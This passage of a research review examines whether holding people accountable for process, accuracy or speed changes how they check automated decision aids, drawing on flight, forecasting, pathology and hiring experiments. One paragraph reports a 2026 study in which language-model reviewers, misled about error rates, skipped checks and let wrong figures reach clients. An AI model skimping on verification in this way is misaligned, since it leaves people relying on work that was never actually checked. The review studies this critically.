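Wilkins's hospital experiment comes closest to testing process accountability with an automated partner. Half of the 40 students expected to justify their strategies to an expert, which is closer to process accountability than anything participants in the 2000 experiment expected to justify. These students gave the AI agent more of their staff than the other half did, but this had little effect on the combined number of patients treated.

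The rules of the simulation help explain the extra sharing. The agent played tit for tat, sharing roughly as much as the student did. The pace changed every four minutes, so that one hospital was busy while the other was quiet. Lending staff in quiet periods and getting help in busy ones was a sensible strategy, and much easier to defend in an interview than keeping nurses idle while the other hospital's waiting room filled up. The students may have shared more because they expected to have to justify their decisions, though they may also have wanted to look generous.

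*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) evidently reports the same experiment and adds that the accountable students took longer to make decisions. This resembles Vieider's finding that people who expected an interview spent more time on the questionnaire. The students may have thought more carefully, or just hesitated. Those who expected an interview didn't report a noticeably heavier workload. On a scale from 0 to 7, they rated mental demand at 3.85 on average, against 3.75 for the other group, effort at 3.10 against 3.40, and frustration at 1.80 against 1.45. The difference in frustration could be due to chance, but with 20 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference in workload.

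The agent gave no advice to check, so the experiment doesn't show whether process accountability helps people catch an aid's errors. It also had no group that was accountable for results. Students who expected to justify how many patients they treated might have shared just as much, or they might have kept their nurses.

*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment that began in October 2025 and is due to run until December 2027, concerns advice that can be wrong. Participants predict demand for a product, with or without an AI forecasting tool, and the experimenters vary how accountable participants are for the AI's errors. This should give better evidence about reliance on an aid, but accountability for errors is closer to outcome accountability, so the experiment may not show whether accountability for the reasoning process makes people check the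 aid.

### Were the process groups simply treated better?

Patil and colleagues object that, in the experiments that favour process accountability, the process groups might have done better because the experimenters seemed to respect them. Telling people that an interviewer wants to hear how they reached their decision suggests that their thinking is worth hearing, whereas promising them a bonus for right answers does not. Even where the outcome group expected an interview, it was to explain why they had succeeded or failed.

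Patil and colleagues say that small changes in wording could have this effect. An experimenter can ask participants to explain their conclusions or require them to, and can tell them to defend their views or ask for help in understanding them. All of these request an explanation, but some sound curious and others accusatory. This concerns the experimenter's respect for participants, whereas Tetlock's condition in the 2017 interview was that participants should respect the audience. An experiment could easily satisfy one condition without the other.

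Patil and colleagues offer this objection as a plausible hypothesis about why the groups differed. Sluga suggests testing it by collecting the instructions from past experiments, asking new participants how respectful the instructions seem, and checking whether the more respectful ones produced larger effects.

Even without that test, we can identify the most vulnerable results. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared people who expected an interview with people who expected only a bonus. In Dalla Via and colleagues' experiment, the outcome group had no opportunity to explain anything. In both cases, the process group differed from the outcome group in whether they had to give an explanation, as well as in what the explanation was about. That is a problem even if respect didn't affect the results. The eye-tracking result is the best evidence that process accountability makes people search, but the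 same people might have searched just as hard before an interview about their results.

The experiments by Simonson and Staw and by Brtek and Motowidlo are stronger on this point, because both groups in each expected an interview, although its tone may have differed. Other researchers then had trouble repeating Simonson and Staw's result. Of the four findings, only Brtek and Motowidlo's on attentiveness avoids both problems, which is little support for a general claim that process accountability beats outcome accountability.

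The objection is weaker against the theory of self-criticism itself. In the 1989 experiment, all the accountable participants expected the same kind of conversation with another participant, so the invitation should have made them feel equally respected. Their thinking became more complex only if they didn't know the other person's views and hadn't yet taken a position. The 2000 flight experiment offers similar evidence for work with an aid, because the invitation to an interview did not make the speed and tracking groups verify more.

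Respect could still matter a good deal to an employer. Patil and colleagues cite research in which close monitoring that signalled distrust made people less creative and less trustworthy. Under process accountability, a supervisor can go through a reviewer's file as if expecting to find laziness, or ask how the reviewer interpreted the payslips. The experiments that favour process accountability mostly resemble the second approach.

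## The case for accountability for accurate outcomes

A supervisor can judge a reviewer only by how many decisions were right, and not by how the reviewer reached them. An organisation wants correct decisions from someone who works with an automated decision aid. A reviewer who is accountable for accuracy also has a reason to watch for anything that threatens it, including the aid's mistakes.

The accuracy group in the 2000 flight experiment checked the aid more, but the experiment had no process group to compare it with. The direct comparisons of process and outcome accountability come from experiments without an aid, and several of the later ones find little difference or favour outcome accountability.

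### Why judge people on accuracy

Sluga's basic argument is that people put their effort into whatever the evaluation covers, so an employer that evaluates something other than what it wants will get effort in the wrong place. This is more likely when the employer evaluates the process. Reviewers who answer for their process have a reason to write a good note on the file, whether or not they pay the right people.

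Accountability for accuracy also covers omissions. If the aid fails to flag a suspicious claim and the reviewer misses it too, that counts as an error even if the reviewer followed every rule for handling flagged claims.

According to Patil and colleagues, advocates of outcome accountability worry that process accountability becomes a ritual, in which employees follow the accepted procedure and then use it to excuse bad results. For example, a reviewer can open a bank statement for two seconds and tick the box to show it was checked. If the reviewer is scored on accuracy, ticking the box won't improve the score when the payment was wrong.

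The same advocates want employers to push people to find ways to control results that seem out of their control. An aid's mistakes can seem out of a reviewer's control, because the reviewer didn't build the aid and can't repair it. But after a few months the reviewer might notice that it misreads payslips from employers who pay fortnightly, and start working those out by hand. Nobody could have written that check into a procedure beforehand, because nobody knew about the fault.

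The best argument for process accountability was that it doesn't punish bad luck. This matters most when a supervisor judges a single decision. Over several hundred claims, one forged payslip that would have fooled anybody makes little difference to a reviewer's record. But the supervisor has to find out how those claims turned out, which is often difficult.

### Cues that have to be judged together

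Process accountability seems to help people most when they can consider one piece of information at a time. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga found in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) that its advantage can disappear when people can't do this.

In the first of their three experiments, 131 students predicted how popular mobile phones would be with elderly customers, on a scale from 0 to 8. The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. Each student made 120 predictions and learned the phone's actual popularity after each one. Half expected to be interviewed about how they made their predictions and were told that their accuracy would not count. The other half expected to be judged on accuracy alone.

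Some students had an elemental task, in which each feature added a fixed amount to the score. If colour was the most important feature, a blue phone might always score three points more than an otherwise identical red one. Other students had a configural task, in which the effect of a feature depended on the rest of the phone. Apart from some random variation, blue might raise the score from 1 to 7 on a tall phone with four buttons, but lower it from 7 to 1 on a wide phone with five.

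The process group made more accurate predictions on the elemental task, but there was no detectable difference on the configural task. A second experiment with 87 students found the same pattern. A third used only an elemental task, with a scale from 0 to 10, and the typical error was 1.38 points in the process group and 1.71 in the outcome group. Those who benefited were mainly students who did badly on a reasoning test or described themselves as less analytical. De Langhe and colleagues think that expecting to explain themselves made these students look for simple rules, such as "blue phones are popular", which more analytical students would have looked for anyway.

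The two groups did about equally well on configural tasks, so Patil and colleagues overstate the result when they summarise this work as showing that outcome accountability improved performance on them. The experiments limit the case for process accountability but provide little support for outcome accountability. They also have a familiar weakness in that only the process group expected an interview.

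Checking an aid is mostly an elemental task, such as seeing whether a gauge is in the red zone or an income is above the limit. There are exceptions, such as the flight task, where the right response to one red gauge depended on whether two others were also red, but the participants knew that rule and didn't have to discover it. If the results carry over, they favour process accountability for ordinary verification.

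Learning when an aid is likely to fail, however, can require noticing a combination of warning signs. The aid in the benefits office might handle self-employed claimants well, and also claimants who moved house during the year, but make mistakes on self-employed claimants who moved. A reviewer who looks for one warning sign at a time would never find this pattern. On this kind of problem, de Langhe's results give no reason to prefer either form of accountability.

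Even the elemental result may be weaker than it first seemed. Sluga repeated the phone task with students from the same pool, after one of the original researchers had reviewed the materials. The process group was again more accurate, but its advantage was about half as large, and the data were also compatible with no difference. The advantage was especially small in a new version where two of the four features were unrelated to popularity. Another paper, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, reports a null result.

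However, the eye-tracking experiment on investment decisions supports process accountability. *How to improve project funding decisions* (van Rinsum, 2020) reports that the process group searched harder, made better decisions and found the best option more often.

### Drilling for oil

Sluga also ran an experiment in which students played geologists who had to choose the most profitable of three drilling sites. They could run up to six free geological tests before each choice, and they knew how accurate each test had been in the past.

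There were two versions. In one, students did best by weighing the results of all six tests. In the other, they did best by following the most accurate test that distinguished between the sites and ignoring the rest. Nobody told them which version they had, so they had to work it out from whether their choices succeeded.

In both groups, another participant playing the manager would evaluate each person. In the process group, the manager would read the person's explanation of their strategy and see which tests they had run, but not whether their choices had worked. In the outcome group, the manager would see only whether the choices had worked. Both groups could win the same bonus for a good evaluation, which makes this a fairer comparison than many earlier ones.

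The outcome group's choices were a few percentage points more accurate in both versions. Sluga had expected the process group to do better in the version that rewarded weighing everything up. The process group also didn't consistently gather more information. Most students in both groups ran nearly all the tests.

The version with one decisive test more closely matches verification. In the flight task the gauges were always right, so a participant who saw a normal gauge should have ignored the aid's warning, however confident it sounded, rather than weighing the two against each other. The results therefore give some reason to think that outcome accountability helps people use contrary evidence once they have seen it. They are weak evidence on whether it gets people to look for that evidence, because participants could look without giving anything up and nearly all of them did.

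Across all the dissertation's experiments, Sluga found small, inconsistent differences that were as likely to favour one kind of accountability as the other.

### Ten months of forecasting

Nearly all of these experiments lasted a single session. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran one for almost ten months, from August 2014 to June 2015, as part of a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. The 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. They gave probabilities and wrote justifications without an automated aid, and could change their forecasts until the question closed.

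The researchers trained the forecasters in good practices, such as looking up how often similar events had happened before, and then randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability. The outcome group answered only for accuracy, and the process group only for the quality of its forecasting process. Half of the process score came from other trained forecasters, who rated how useful the written justifications were, and half came from behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The hybrid group answered for both process and accuracy, weighted equally.

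The researchers measured accuracy with Brier scores, which run from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. Someone who gives an event a 75% chance scores 0.125 if it happens and 1.125 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. The first row below shows the scores for each group's averaged forecasts. The second shows how often people changed their own forecast after reading a justification.

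| | Process | Hybrid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Readers who changed their forecast | 10.6% | 9.9% | 8.2% |

The process group wrote the most persuasive justifications and made the least accurate forecasts. Its persuasiveness helped readers, because those who changed their forecasts usually moved them in the right direction. But a supervisor who judged the three groups by how convincing they sounded would have ranked the least accurate one first.

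A forecasting group with no accountability did even worse, scoring 0.41 against 0.28 for a group held accountable for outcomes. However, the researchers acknowledge that the two groups were poorly matched, so this comparison is less reliable than the others.

The differences also took time to appear. Individual forecasters in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. Chang and colleagues had predicted that process accountability would do better at first, because good practices protect beginners from obvious mistakes, and that it would later hold people back. The results supported only the second prediction. Individual forecasters in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group throughout.

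A single-session experiment would have ended while the two groups were still tied. This is a reason for caution about short experiments that favour process accountability, and about the 2000 flight experiment, in which participants flew only five trials. They had little time to learn where the aid tended to fail, and the freedom to invent their own checks should start to help only once they have learned this.

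Outcome accountability doesn't always hold up better over time, though. Sluga describes an experiment by Davis and colleagues on a complex task that imitated military decision-making. The outcome group performed better overall, but its performance declined more over time than the process group's. An office that wants reviewers to stay alert for years can't assume that the forecasting result is typical.

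The forecasting experiment also varied feedback along with accountability. Everyone learned how events had turned out, but the outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month, while the process group got a detailed breakdown only after the season ended. Regular scores might have improved the process group's forecasts too. An employer who wanted to match the outcome group's success would probably have to provide regular scores as well as accountability, which is easy when every question has a closing date and a clear answer.

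(Chang and colleagues also cite the 1999 flight experiment as evidence that outcome accountability makes pilots better at improvising than process accountability does. That experiment tested neither kind of accountability.)

### An aid that is often wrong

The combat experiment by Shah and Bliss gave 52 students an automated aid that was right 60% of the time for some and 80% for the others. Among students who were not held accountable, those with the less accurate aid made more identification errors. This difference disappeared among the accountable students.

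We would expect this if accountability made students rely more on their own search. A student who simply copied the aid would be wrong 40% of the time with the worse aid and 20% with the better one, while a student who searched the display carefully would do about equally well with either.

But someone who ignored the aid would also do equally well with either, and would waste all its correct advice. To rule this out, we would need to know how often the accountable students rejected good advice. The groups were also small, with only 13 students in each of the four if the students were split evenly.

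The abstract describes the students as accountable but does not specify what they were accountable for. The result therefore supports holding people accountable when they work with an unreliable aid, but it is not clear evidence for outcome accountability in particular.

### Giving up a good rule

People who badly want to be right can also reject advice they should have followed. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen showed this in 1986 with a simple written rule in place of an automated aid. Participants saw students' grades in three courses and guessed whether each student had graduated with honours. The experimenters told them they would be right 70% of the time if they guessed "honours" for anyone with at least two A's and "no honours" for everyone else.

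Participants whose evaluation and rewards depended on accuracy departed from the rule more often than the comparison group, and they did worse as a result. When people underrely on the rule in this way without better information, each departure lowers their chance of being right from 70% to 30%. Someone who follows the rule in 80 of 100 cases and departs from it at random in the other 20 can expect to get 62 right instead of 70.

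Patil and colleagues interpret the same result more favorably, saying it shows that outcome accountability can motivate people to look for new strategies where the established procedure is inadequate. That may be true in general, but here people looked for a better strategy and ended up with a worse one.

The experiment also offered bonuses without an interview, so its results may show more about the effects of payment than of accountability. Having to explain to an interviewer why they had ignored a rule that works 70% of the time might have discouraged participants from making the worst guesses.

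How far this applies to an automated aid depends on whether people have anything to check it against. Participants in the 1986 experiment had three grades and a rule that already used them, so they were guessing whenever they departed from the rule. Someone who rejects a fire warning after looking at five normal indicators has evidence for doing so. Pressure to be accurate is most dangerous when an aid is usually right and people can't see the evidence behind its advice. They may then start overruling it on hunches, most of which will be wrong if the aid is right 94% of the time.

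### Mistakes that nobody traces

The most serious practical objection is that employers often don't know whether a decision was right, either because the result takes years to appear or because nobody follows it up.

The mistakes that come to light can also be a misleading sample. If the benefits office wrongly refuses a claimant, they may appeal, but if it wrongly pays them, they will probably keep quiet. Reviewers who answer for known mistakes would soon learn that approving a claim is safer than refusing it, and since their aid mostly recommends approval, they would have even less reason to question it. Sluga similarly argues that if an employer has to judge people on a poor substitute for the outcome it cares about, this can distort their work as badly as judging them on process.

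Checking a random sample of decisions would remove this bias, but it takes a lot of work when the aid is usually right. Suppose one reviewer accepts everything from an aid that is right 94% of the time, while another catches half its errors without rejecting any good advice. The first reviewer will be right 94% of the time and the second 97%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a supervisor would need to investigate about 750 decisions from each.

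Test cases are a much easier way to find out. The office can mix in a few invented claims whose answers it already knows, and have the aid give the wrong recommendation on them. With five such claims, the first reviewer will catch none, while the second has a 97% chance of catching at least one. The office also learns the result the same day, so it can give reviewers regular scores like those the forecasters had.

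The flight experiments worked in much this way, since the researchers planned all of the aid's failures. In ordinary work, if all the test claims contain wrong advice, reviewers can do well on them by rejecting everything that looks slightly odd, so some should be unusual claims on which the aid is right. Others should be claims that the aid should have flagged but didn't, so that the test includes omission errors. Covering those errors was one of the main reasons to judge people on accuracy.

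Reviewers must also be unable to recognise the test claims, or they will check only those. The number of test claims has to stay low too. Adding ten wrong recommendations to a thousand ordinary ones, of which 60 are already wrong, raises the error rate reviewers see from 6% to about 7%, which is unlikely to change how much they trust the aid. Adding a hundred would raise it to about 15%, and reviewers might reasonably start rejecting good advice.

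Test cases can only contain mistakes that somebody has thought of. A reviewer who discovers the problem with fortnightly payslips gets no credit for it if none of the test claims includes one. A colleague who has only learned what the test claims usually look like may get a better score. The office could partly fix this by asking reviewers to report new faults, rewarding them when they do, and adding those faults to the next set of test claims.

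## The case for accountability for speed

A reviewer who answers only for accuracy has no reason to hurry. If another ten minutes with the bank statements makes the right answer slightly more likely, the reviewer should spend them, because delaying other claims doesn't affect the reviewer's score. Accountability for speed makes that delay count against the reviewer.

In the 2000 flight experiment, people who had to justify their speed verified the aid less than people who thought nobody was recording them. This result counts against accountability for speed only if the skipped checks were worth the time they would have taken.

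### What a slow decision costs

Some decisions lose their value if they take too long. In the flight task, participants who spent more than ten seconds comparing displays missed the event. Delay is more serious in emergency medicine. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on AI support in time-critical medical events, describes staff who rely on rules of thumb because they make many decisions quickly and with poor access to information. A doctor who waits for complete information may treat the patient too late.

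Smaller delays add up too. A benefits reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each claim clears 40 in an eight-hour day. Adding a five-minute check to every claim would cut that to 28. The other 12 claimants would go without a decision that day, and a reviewer accountable only for process or outcomes would not have to answer for the delay, because there is no decision yet to judge.

Offices often buy an aid to save this time. Suppose the aid is right 94% of the time and a five-minute check catches every mistake. Checking 100 claims then takes 500 minutes and finds six errors, or about 83 minutes per error. That is worthwhile if a wrong approval means a year of wrong payments, but not if the claimant would have phoned the next morning and somebody could have fixed the mistake in 15 minutes.

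### Can it be reasonable not to look?

In a well-known defence of people who seldom check, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure of an automated system doesn't show that an operator is complacent, though researchers often treat it that way. An operator with several displays can look at only one at a time, so checking a reliable system takes attention away from the others. A display that rarely shows a problem therefore deserves few looks, and an operator who looks exactly as often as they should will still miss whatever happens between looks. For example, a person who glances at a gauge every 20 seconds will miss about half of all events that last ten seconds. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's conclusion that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design."

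On this view, we can call someone complacent only after working out how often they should have looked and finding that they looked less.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. It found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task. This suggests that people neglect the automated task because something else demands their attention, whether or not they have judged the automated task safe to leave alone.

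It describes the flight task well, because the joystick needed constant attention. But it is only a weak reply to Moray and Inagaki. When operators have competing work, looking at the aid takes attention away from that work, so even a perfectly rational operator would look less often when busy. Both accounts predict the same pattern, and to tell them apart we need an independent standard for how much looking is enough.

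In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to model the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. Their model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and identified the one with the lowest. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which counts against the simple idea that people should check a more reliable system less often. They then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. Participants with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others but improved over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency. These participants seem instead to have been slowly learning how to divide their attention.

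The students in the 1999 flight experiment are harder to defend. They underestimated the aid's reliability, which gave them more reason to watch the gauges than its true record would have, and they still missed many of the events it didn't flag. (Nobody told them what a miss would cost compared with a lapse in tracking, so we can't say exactly how much watching would have been right.)

Rational neglect also depends on knowing how often the aid fails. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows what can happen otherwise, although its reviewers were apparently language models and people may behave differently. The reviewers looked for wrong figures in client briefs, 30% of which were defective. When they knew the true rate, all 40 reviews included at least one lookup and no wrong figure reached the client. When they thought the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookups, and a wrong figure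 got through in 22.5% of briefs. By the experiment's accounting, misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and added 135 minutes of later work.

People form such impressions from experience, which can mislead them. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015. The track workers had already walked back from the site once with trains running, without incident, and assumed they could do it again after lunch. They had no automated aid, but a reviewer whose last 50 approvals caused no trouble might reason similarly.

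Even if Moray and Inagaki are right, their argument supports checking the right amount. A speed target pushes people to check less, even if they already check too little. It helps an office whose reviewers reread every payslip three times but harms one whose reviewers already skip most of them, so an employer has to know whether its reviewers check too much or too little before setting a target.

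### A deadline, a bonus and an interview

People often describe three different arrangements as "time pressure". A deadline prevents people from taking longer. A reward for speed lets them take longer, but they lose some or all of the reward if they do. Accountability for speed means they expect to explain to someone why they took as long as they did.

If a claimant's payslips don't match the bank statements, a reviewer with a three-minute deadline has to decide before sorting out the discrepancy. A reviewer who gets a bonus for every claim cleared can sort it out but loses some money. A reviewer who has to justify delays can sort it out and explain why it took longer, which a reasonable supervisor will accept. Accountability for speed could therefore be the gentlest of these three kinds of time pressure, provided that the supervisor listens to the reasons and doesn't just read out the average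 time.

The speed group in the 2000 experiment is the only group known to have been held accountable for speed while using an automated aid. Its members checked less, but they could hardly have told an interviewer in advance which checks would be worthwhile. The other evidence concerns deadlines and payments.

In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), 180 participants classified distorted images with AI advice under a time limit. They could accept the AI's label straight away, or move to another screen, where the advice disappeared, and choose from 16 categories themselves. Working independently left less time for the other images. The researchers designed a bonus scheme to counter this disincentive, and it reduced overreliance. They also warned that badly designed incentives can make performance worse. A flat payment per finished item seems a likely example, since it rewards accepting the label.

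### Judging hotel reviews under pressure

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, studied pressure from payments and later from a time limit. Online workers read hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or written to deceive. They answered, saw the AI's prediction, and then kept or changed their answer. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, although it was right on 86% of the full test set.

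In the first experiment, 40 people received fixed pay and 45 could lose a bonus. The second group lost 80 cents of a possible $2 for each mistake on eight high-stakes reviews, so three mistakes left them with none of it. They lost 10 cents of a possible $1 for each mistake on eight low-stakes reviews.

When the stakes were high, people on performance pay who had started with a wrong answer were more likely than people on fixed pay to switch when the AI was right. They were no better at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong, and when the stakes were low, people on performance pay were worse at this than the fixed-pay group. According to the paper's abstract, people use advice more appropriately when the stakes are high. But overall accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with performance pay, about the same as tossing a coin, and the differences in how people used the advice were also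 tiny.

A revised version of the paper, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reports an experiment in which every participant worked under three conditions. In one they earned a bonus for correct answers, in another they also lost money for errors, and in the third they had a 30-second time limit. Some participants saw no explanation of the AI's prediction, some saw the words that had influenced it, and some saw a short explanation written by ChatGPT.

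| Condition | Right before AI advice | Right after AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for correct answers | 52% | 55% |
| Added loss for errors | 54% | 55% |
| 30-second limit | 51% | 52% |

The time limit went with slightly lower accuracy both before and after the advice. (These figures need some caution. The paper prints the same ones for all three explanation groups, yet also reports that accuracy differed between the groups, so some of them must be wrong.)

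The clearest effect of pressure was that people stuck to a correct answer less often when the advice was wrong. A statistical model covering all the groups estimated the drop at about 15%, with a plausible range from 1.5% to 28%. The model has a single term for pressure, so it doesn't separate the time limit from the threat of losing money. In direct comparisons, both the time limit and the added loss made a detectable difference to how often people stuck to a correct answer, but only among those who saw ChatGPT's explanations. The time limit also affected how often that group took right advice, but the model found no clear effect of pressure on this across all participants.

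A fluent explanation may be especially persuasive when there is little time to question it. But these participants could check the AI only against the review itself, and they could barely tell genuine reviews from fake ones. The experiment therefore measured whether they preferred their own guess or the AI's. An extra minute is much more useful to someone who can check the AI against evidence such as a bank statement.

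### Pathologists with ten seconds

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again, this time with an AI's prediction shown. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

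| | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right judgements overturned by wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.42 | 27.79 |

Anyone arguing for speed would cite the first two rows. The experts were more accurate with the AI and ten seconds than without it and with unlimited time. The unaided round always came first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but the two-week gap should have limited that effect.

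The countdown made the experts rely on the AI more, but it didn't increase the number of cases in which wrong advice overturned a right judgement (one on the correct side of the 25% threshold that matters for DNA sequencing). Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these errors more severe. The last row is consistent with that, but with 19 cases on each side and a wide spread within each, the eight-point gap could easily be chance. They also note that pathologists usually feel rushed because they have many cases, which a countdown on each image may not imitate well.

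At the 25% threshold, the AI's advice corrected 29 wrong judgements but made 38 right ones wrong. An aid can bring estimates closer to the truth on average and still cause more errors than it corrects at the threshold where a decision changes.

Earlier results on time pressure are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied on automation more when hurried and others in which they relied on it less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an experiment in which people were more likely to switch from their first decision to the AI's when they had more time. It also describes another in which people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the advice before making any decision.

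Extra time doesn't always go into checking. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), a different paper from Haduong and Smith's with the same main title, people facing higher stakes deliberated longer and, if anything, followed wrong AI advice more often. A supervisor who slows everybody down might make them hesitate more without getting them to check more.

### Four minutes a case

Workplaces can enforce a pace more firmly than experimenters can. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that court staff typically spend about four minutes reviewing each default judgment, in which a court can rule for one side because the other never responded. In that time, staff have to decide whether the case meets a list of legal requirements. Four minutes is a typical time, not a quota, and the staff are reviewing legal papers rather than an automated decision. But if a court introduced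 an aid and expected the same pace, staff would have little time to check its work.

In the paper's experiment, less experienced participants had ten minutes per case, and some of them saw an AI's recommendations with citations to the files. If time ran out, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied. That rule made the experiment manageable, but in a real office it would mean approving requirements because the reviewer ran out of time. Anyone setting a time limit has to decide what happens to cases that exceed it, and sending them to a colleague is safer than approving them automatically.

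Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that productivity targets and scarce time push public officials towards routinely accepting AI output. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't document a particular office, but it draws on Spatola's own research. In that research, AI systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and people who had come to rely on them were worse at spotting even obvious errors. If that also happens at work, a speed target could look successful for months while the aid performed well, then cause harm when the aid started to fail.

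### When speed is a reasonable target

Speed is easiest to defend where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. If an aid sorts incoming letters by department and a clerk approves its choices, a misdirected letter takes a minute to forward. Having the clerk read every letter twice would make little sense. An appeal can also reverse a wrongly refused benefit, but it can't undo any rent payment the claimant missed while waiting.

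It can also be reasonable to hurry a first reviewer if a second person then checks the evidence independently and has enough time to do so. Simply adding a second reviewer is a weak safeguard, since adding another crew member had no detectable effect on errors in Skitka's second flight experiment. Two hurried reviewers may each assume that the other opened the bank statements.

Employers should also look at whose time they are saving. In *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers saved the 21 minutes, but whoever dealt with the errors later spent the 135 minutes. A manager who timed only the reviewers would have seen an improvement. Employers could instead time each claim until it is finally settled, including corrections and appeals, so that a quick approval that is reopened three weeks later counts as slow. This would still miss mistakes that nobody reports.

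## The case that accountability changes checking less than supposed

Sceptics doubt that people work differently once they know what they will have to answer for, though the arguments for process, outcome and speed accountability all depend on it. When a benefits office announces that its reviewers are accountable for their decisions, some reviewers won't believe anyone will ask. Others will believe it but not know which documents would expose the aid's mistakes, or will decide that avoiding an awkward conversation isn't worth the effort of reading them.

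In the 2000 flight experiment, students who expected to justify their accuracy checked more, which is evidence against a sweeping version of this view, though having accuracy as a goal might have had the same effect on its own. But professional pilots showed no such effect in another experiment, and other researchers have had mixed results from telling people to check, reminding them of their responsibility and paying them to be right.

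### Pilots who felt accountable anyway

Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick published the study of pilots in 1998, and *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* (Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu, 2012) describes its method. The experimenters told one group of airline pilots to expect an evaluation of how they used the automated systems, followed by an interview in which they would be asked to justify their performance and strategies. They told the other group that the data-collection computer had broken down, so nobody would record their performance. To make this convincing, the experimenters switched off the monitors at the observation station and pointed the video camera away from the pilots.

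The two groups' performance did not differ significantly. However, some pilots reported on a questionnaire after the flight that they felt more accountable than others did for their performance and for how they had worked with the automation. These pilots had double-checked the automation more often and made fewer omission errors.

People who feel accountable may check more for reasons other than the feeling itself. The experimenters assigned the instructions but did not control who felt accountable, and as in the 1996 studies by Burdick and colleagues, those who did may differ from others in other ways. A conscientious pilot might both feel accountable and check the instruments, without either causing the other. In the same study, more experienced pilots showed more automation bias, so if newer pilots also feel more closely watched, their inexperience could explain both the feeling and the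 checking.

The checking might even have made pilots feel accountable. A pilot who has just spent a flight comparing instruments has good reason to report on a questionnaire that they felt accountable for their work. Pilots' recollections were also unreliable, since some remembered seeing cues that they expected but that had not been there.

The lack of a difference between the assigned groups could also mean either that feeling more accountable had little effect on pilots' performance, or that the instructions didn't make them feel more accountable, in which case the experiment never tested the effect of that feeling. The second seems more likely. Airline pilots answer to employers and regulators throughout their careers, and a broken computer is unlikely to persuade them that their flying doesn't matter. Students have no such habits, which may be why they responded to accountability when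 pilots did not.

This explanation defends the theory but isn't much help to employers. Reviewers in a benefits office already have managers, and telling them again that they are accountable may have as little effect as it had on the pilots.

### Why an order to verify may not work

In Skitka's second flight experiment, training reduced commission errors, but an order to verify, a "Verify" prompt and a second crew member had no detectable effect. The experiment's design may help explain this.

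The prompt appeared with every directive, so it didn't indicate which ones were wrong. The second crew member was given 75 multiplication problems to stand in for a co-pilot's other duties, and only the pilot pressed the buttons. Skitka had thought that a companion might make people try harder, as an audience sometimes does, or make them leave the work to each other. But the pilot didn't have to justify anything to the co-pilot, so this tested the effect of company more than that of accountability.

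The training included the same order to verify every directive, and it also explained the two kinds of error. A sceptic can conclude that the other students did not understand what could go wrong, and that a stronger sense of duty would not have helped them understand it.

The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Skitka reports that the trained group did better than both the students who only received the order and those told that they could verify. But if the 96 one- and two-person crews were evenly divided, there were only 32 in each group. Given how much scores varied, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the trained and order-only groups about one time in seven. The order itself might also have helped. Its true effect could plausibly have ranged from a slight increase in errors to a reduction of about one and a half out of six, which is more than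 the training appeared to achieve.

Even the trained students followed 43% of the wrong directives. They had been told in training to keep watching the gauges when the aid was silent, but this didn't make it any easier to do so while steering, and they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

### A warning and a reminder

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, compared information about an aid's errors with a reminder of responsibility. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as personnel managers and fill two vacancies. For each vacancy, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could discover these errors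 only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

One group received basic instructions. A second also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. A third read that European data-protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision, that participants were therefore obliged to verify the dashboard's ratings, and that they were responsible for the selection. Finally, they read that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

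| Average per person | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
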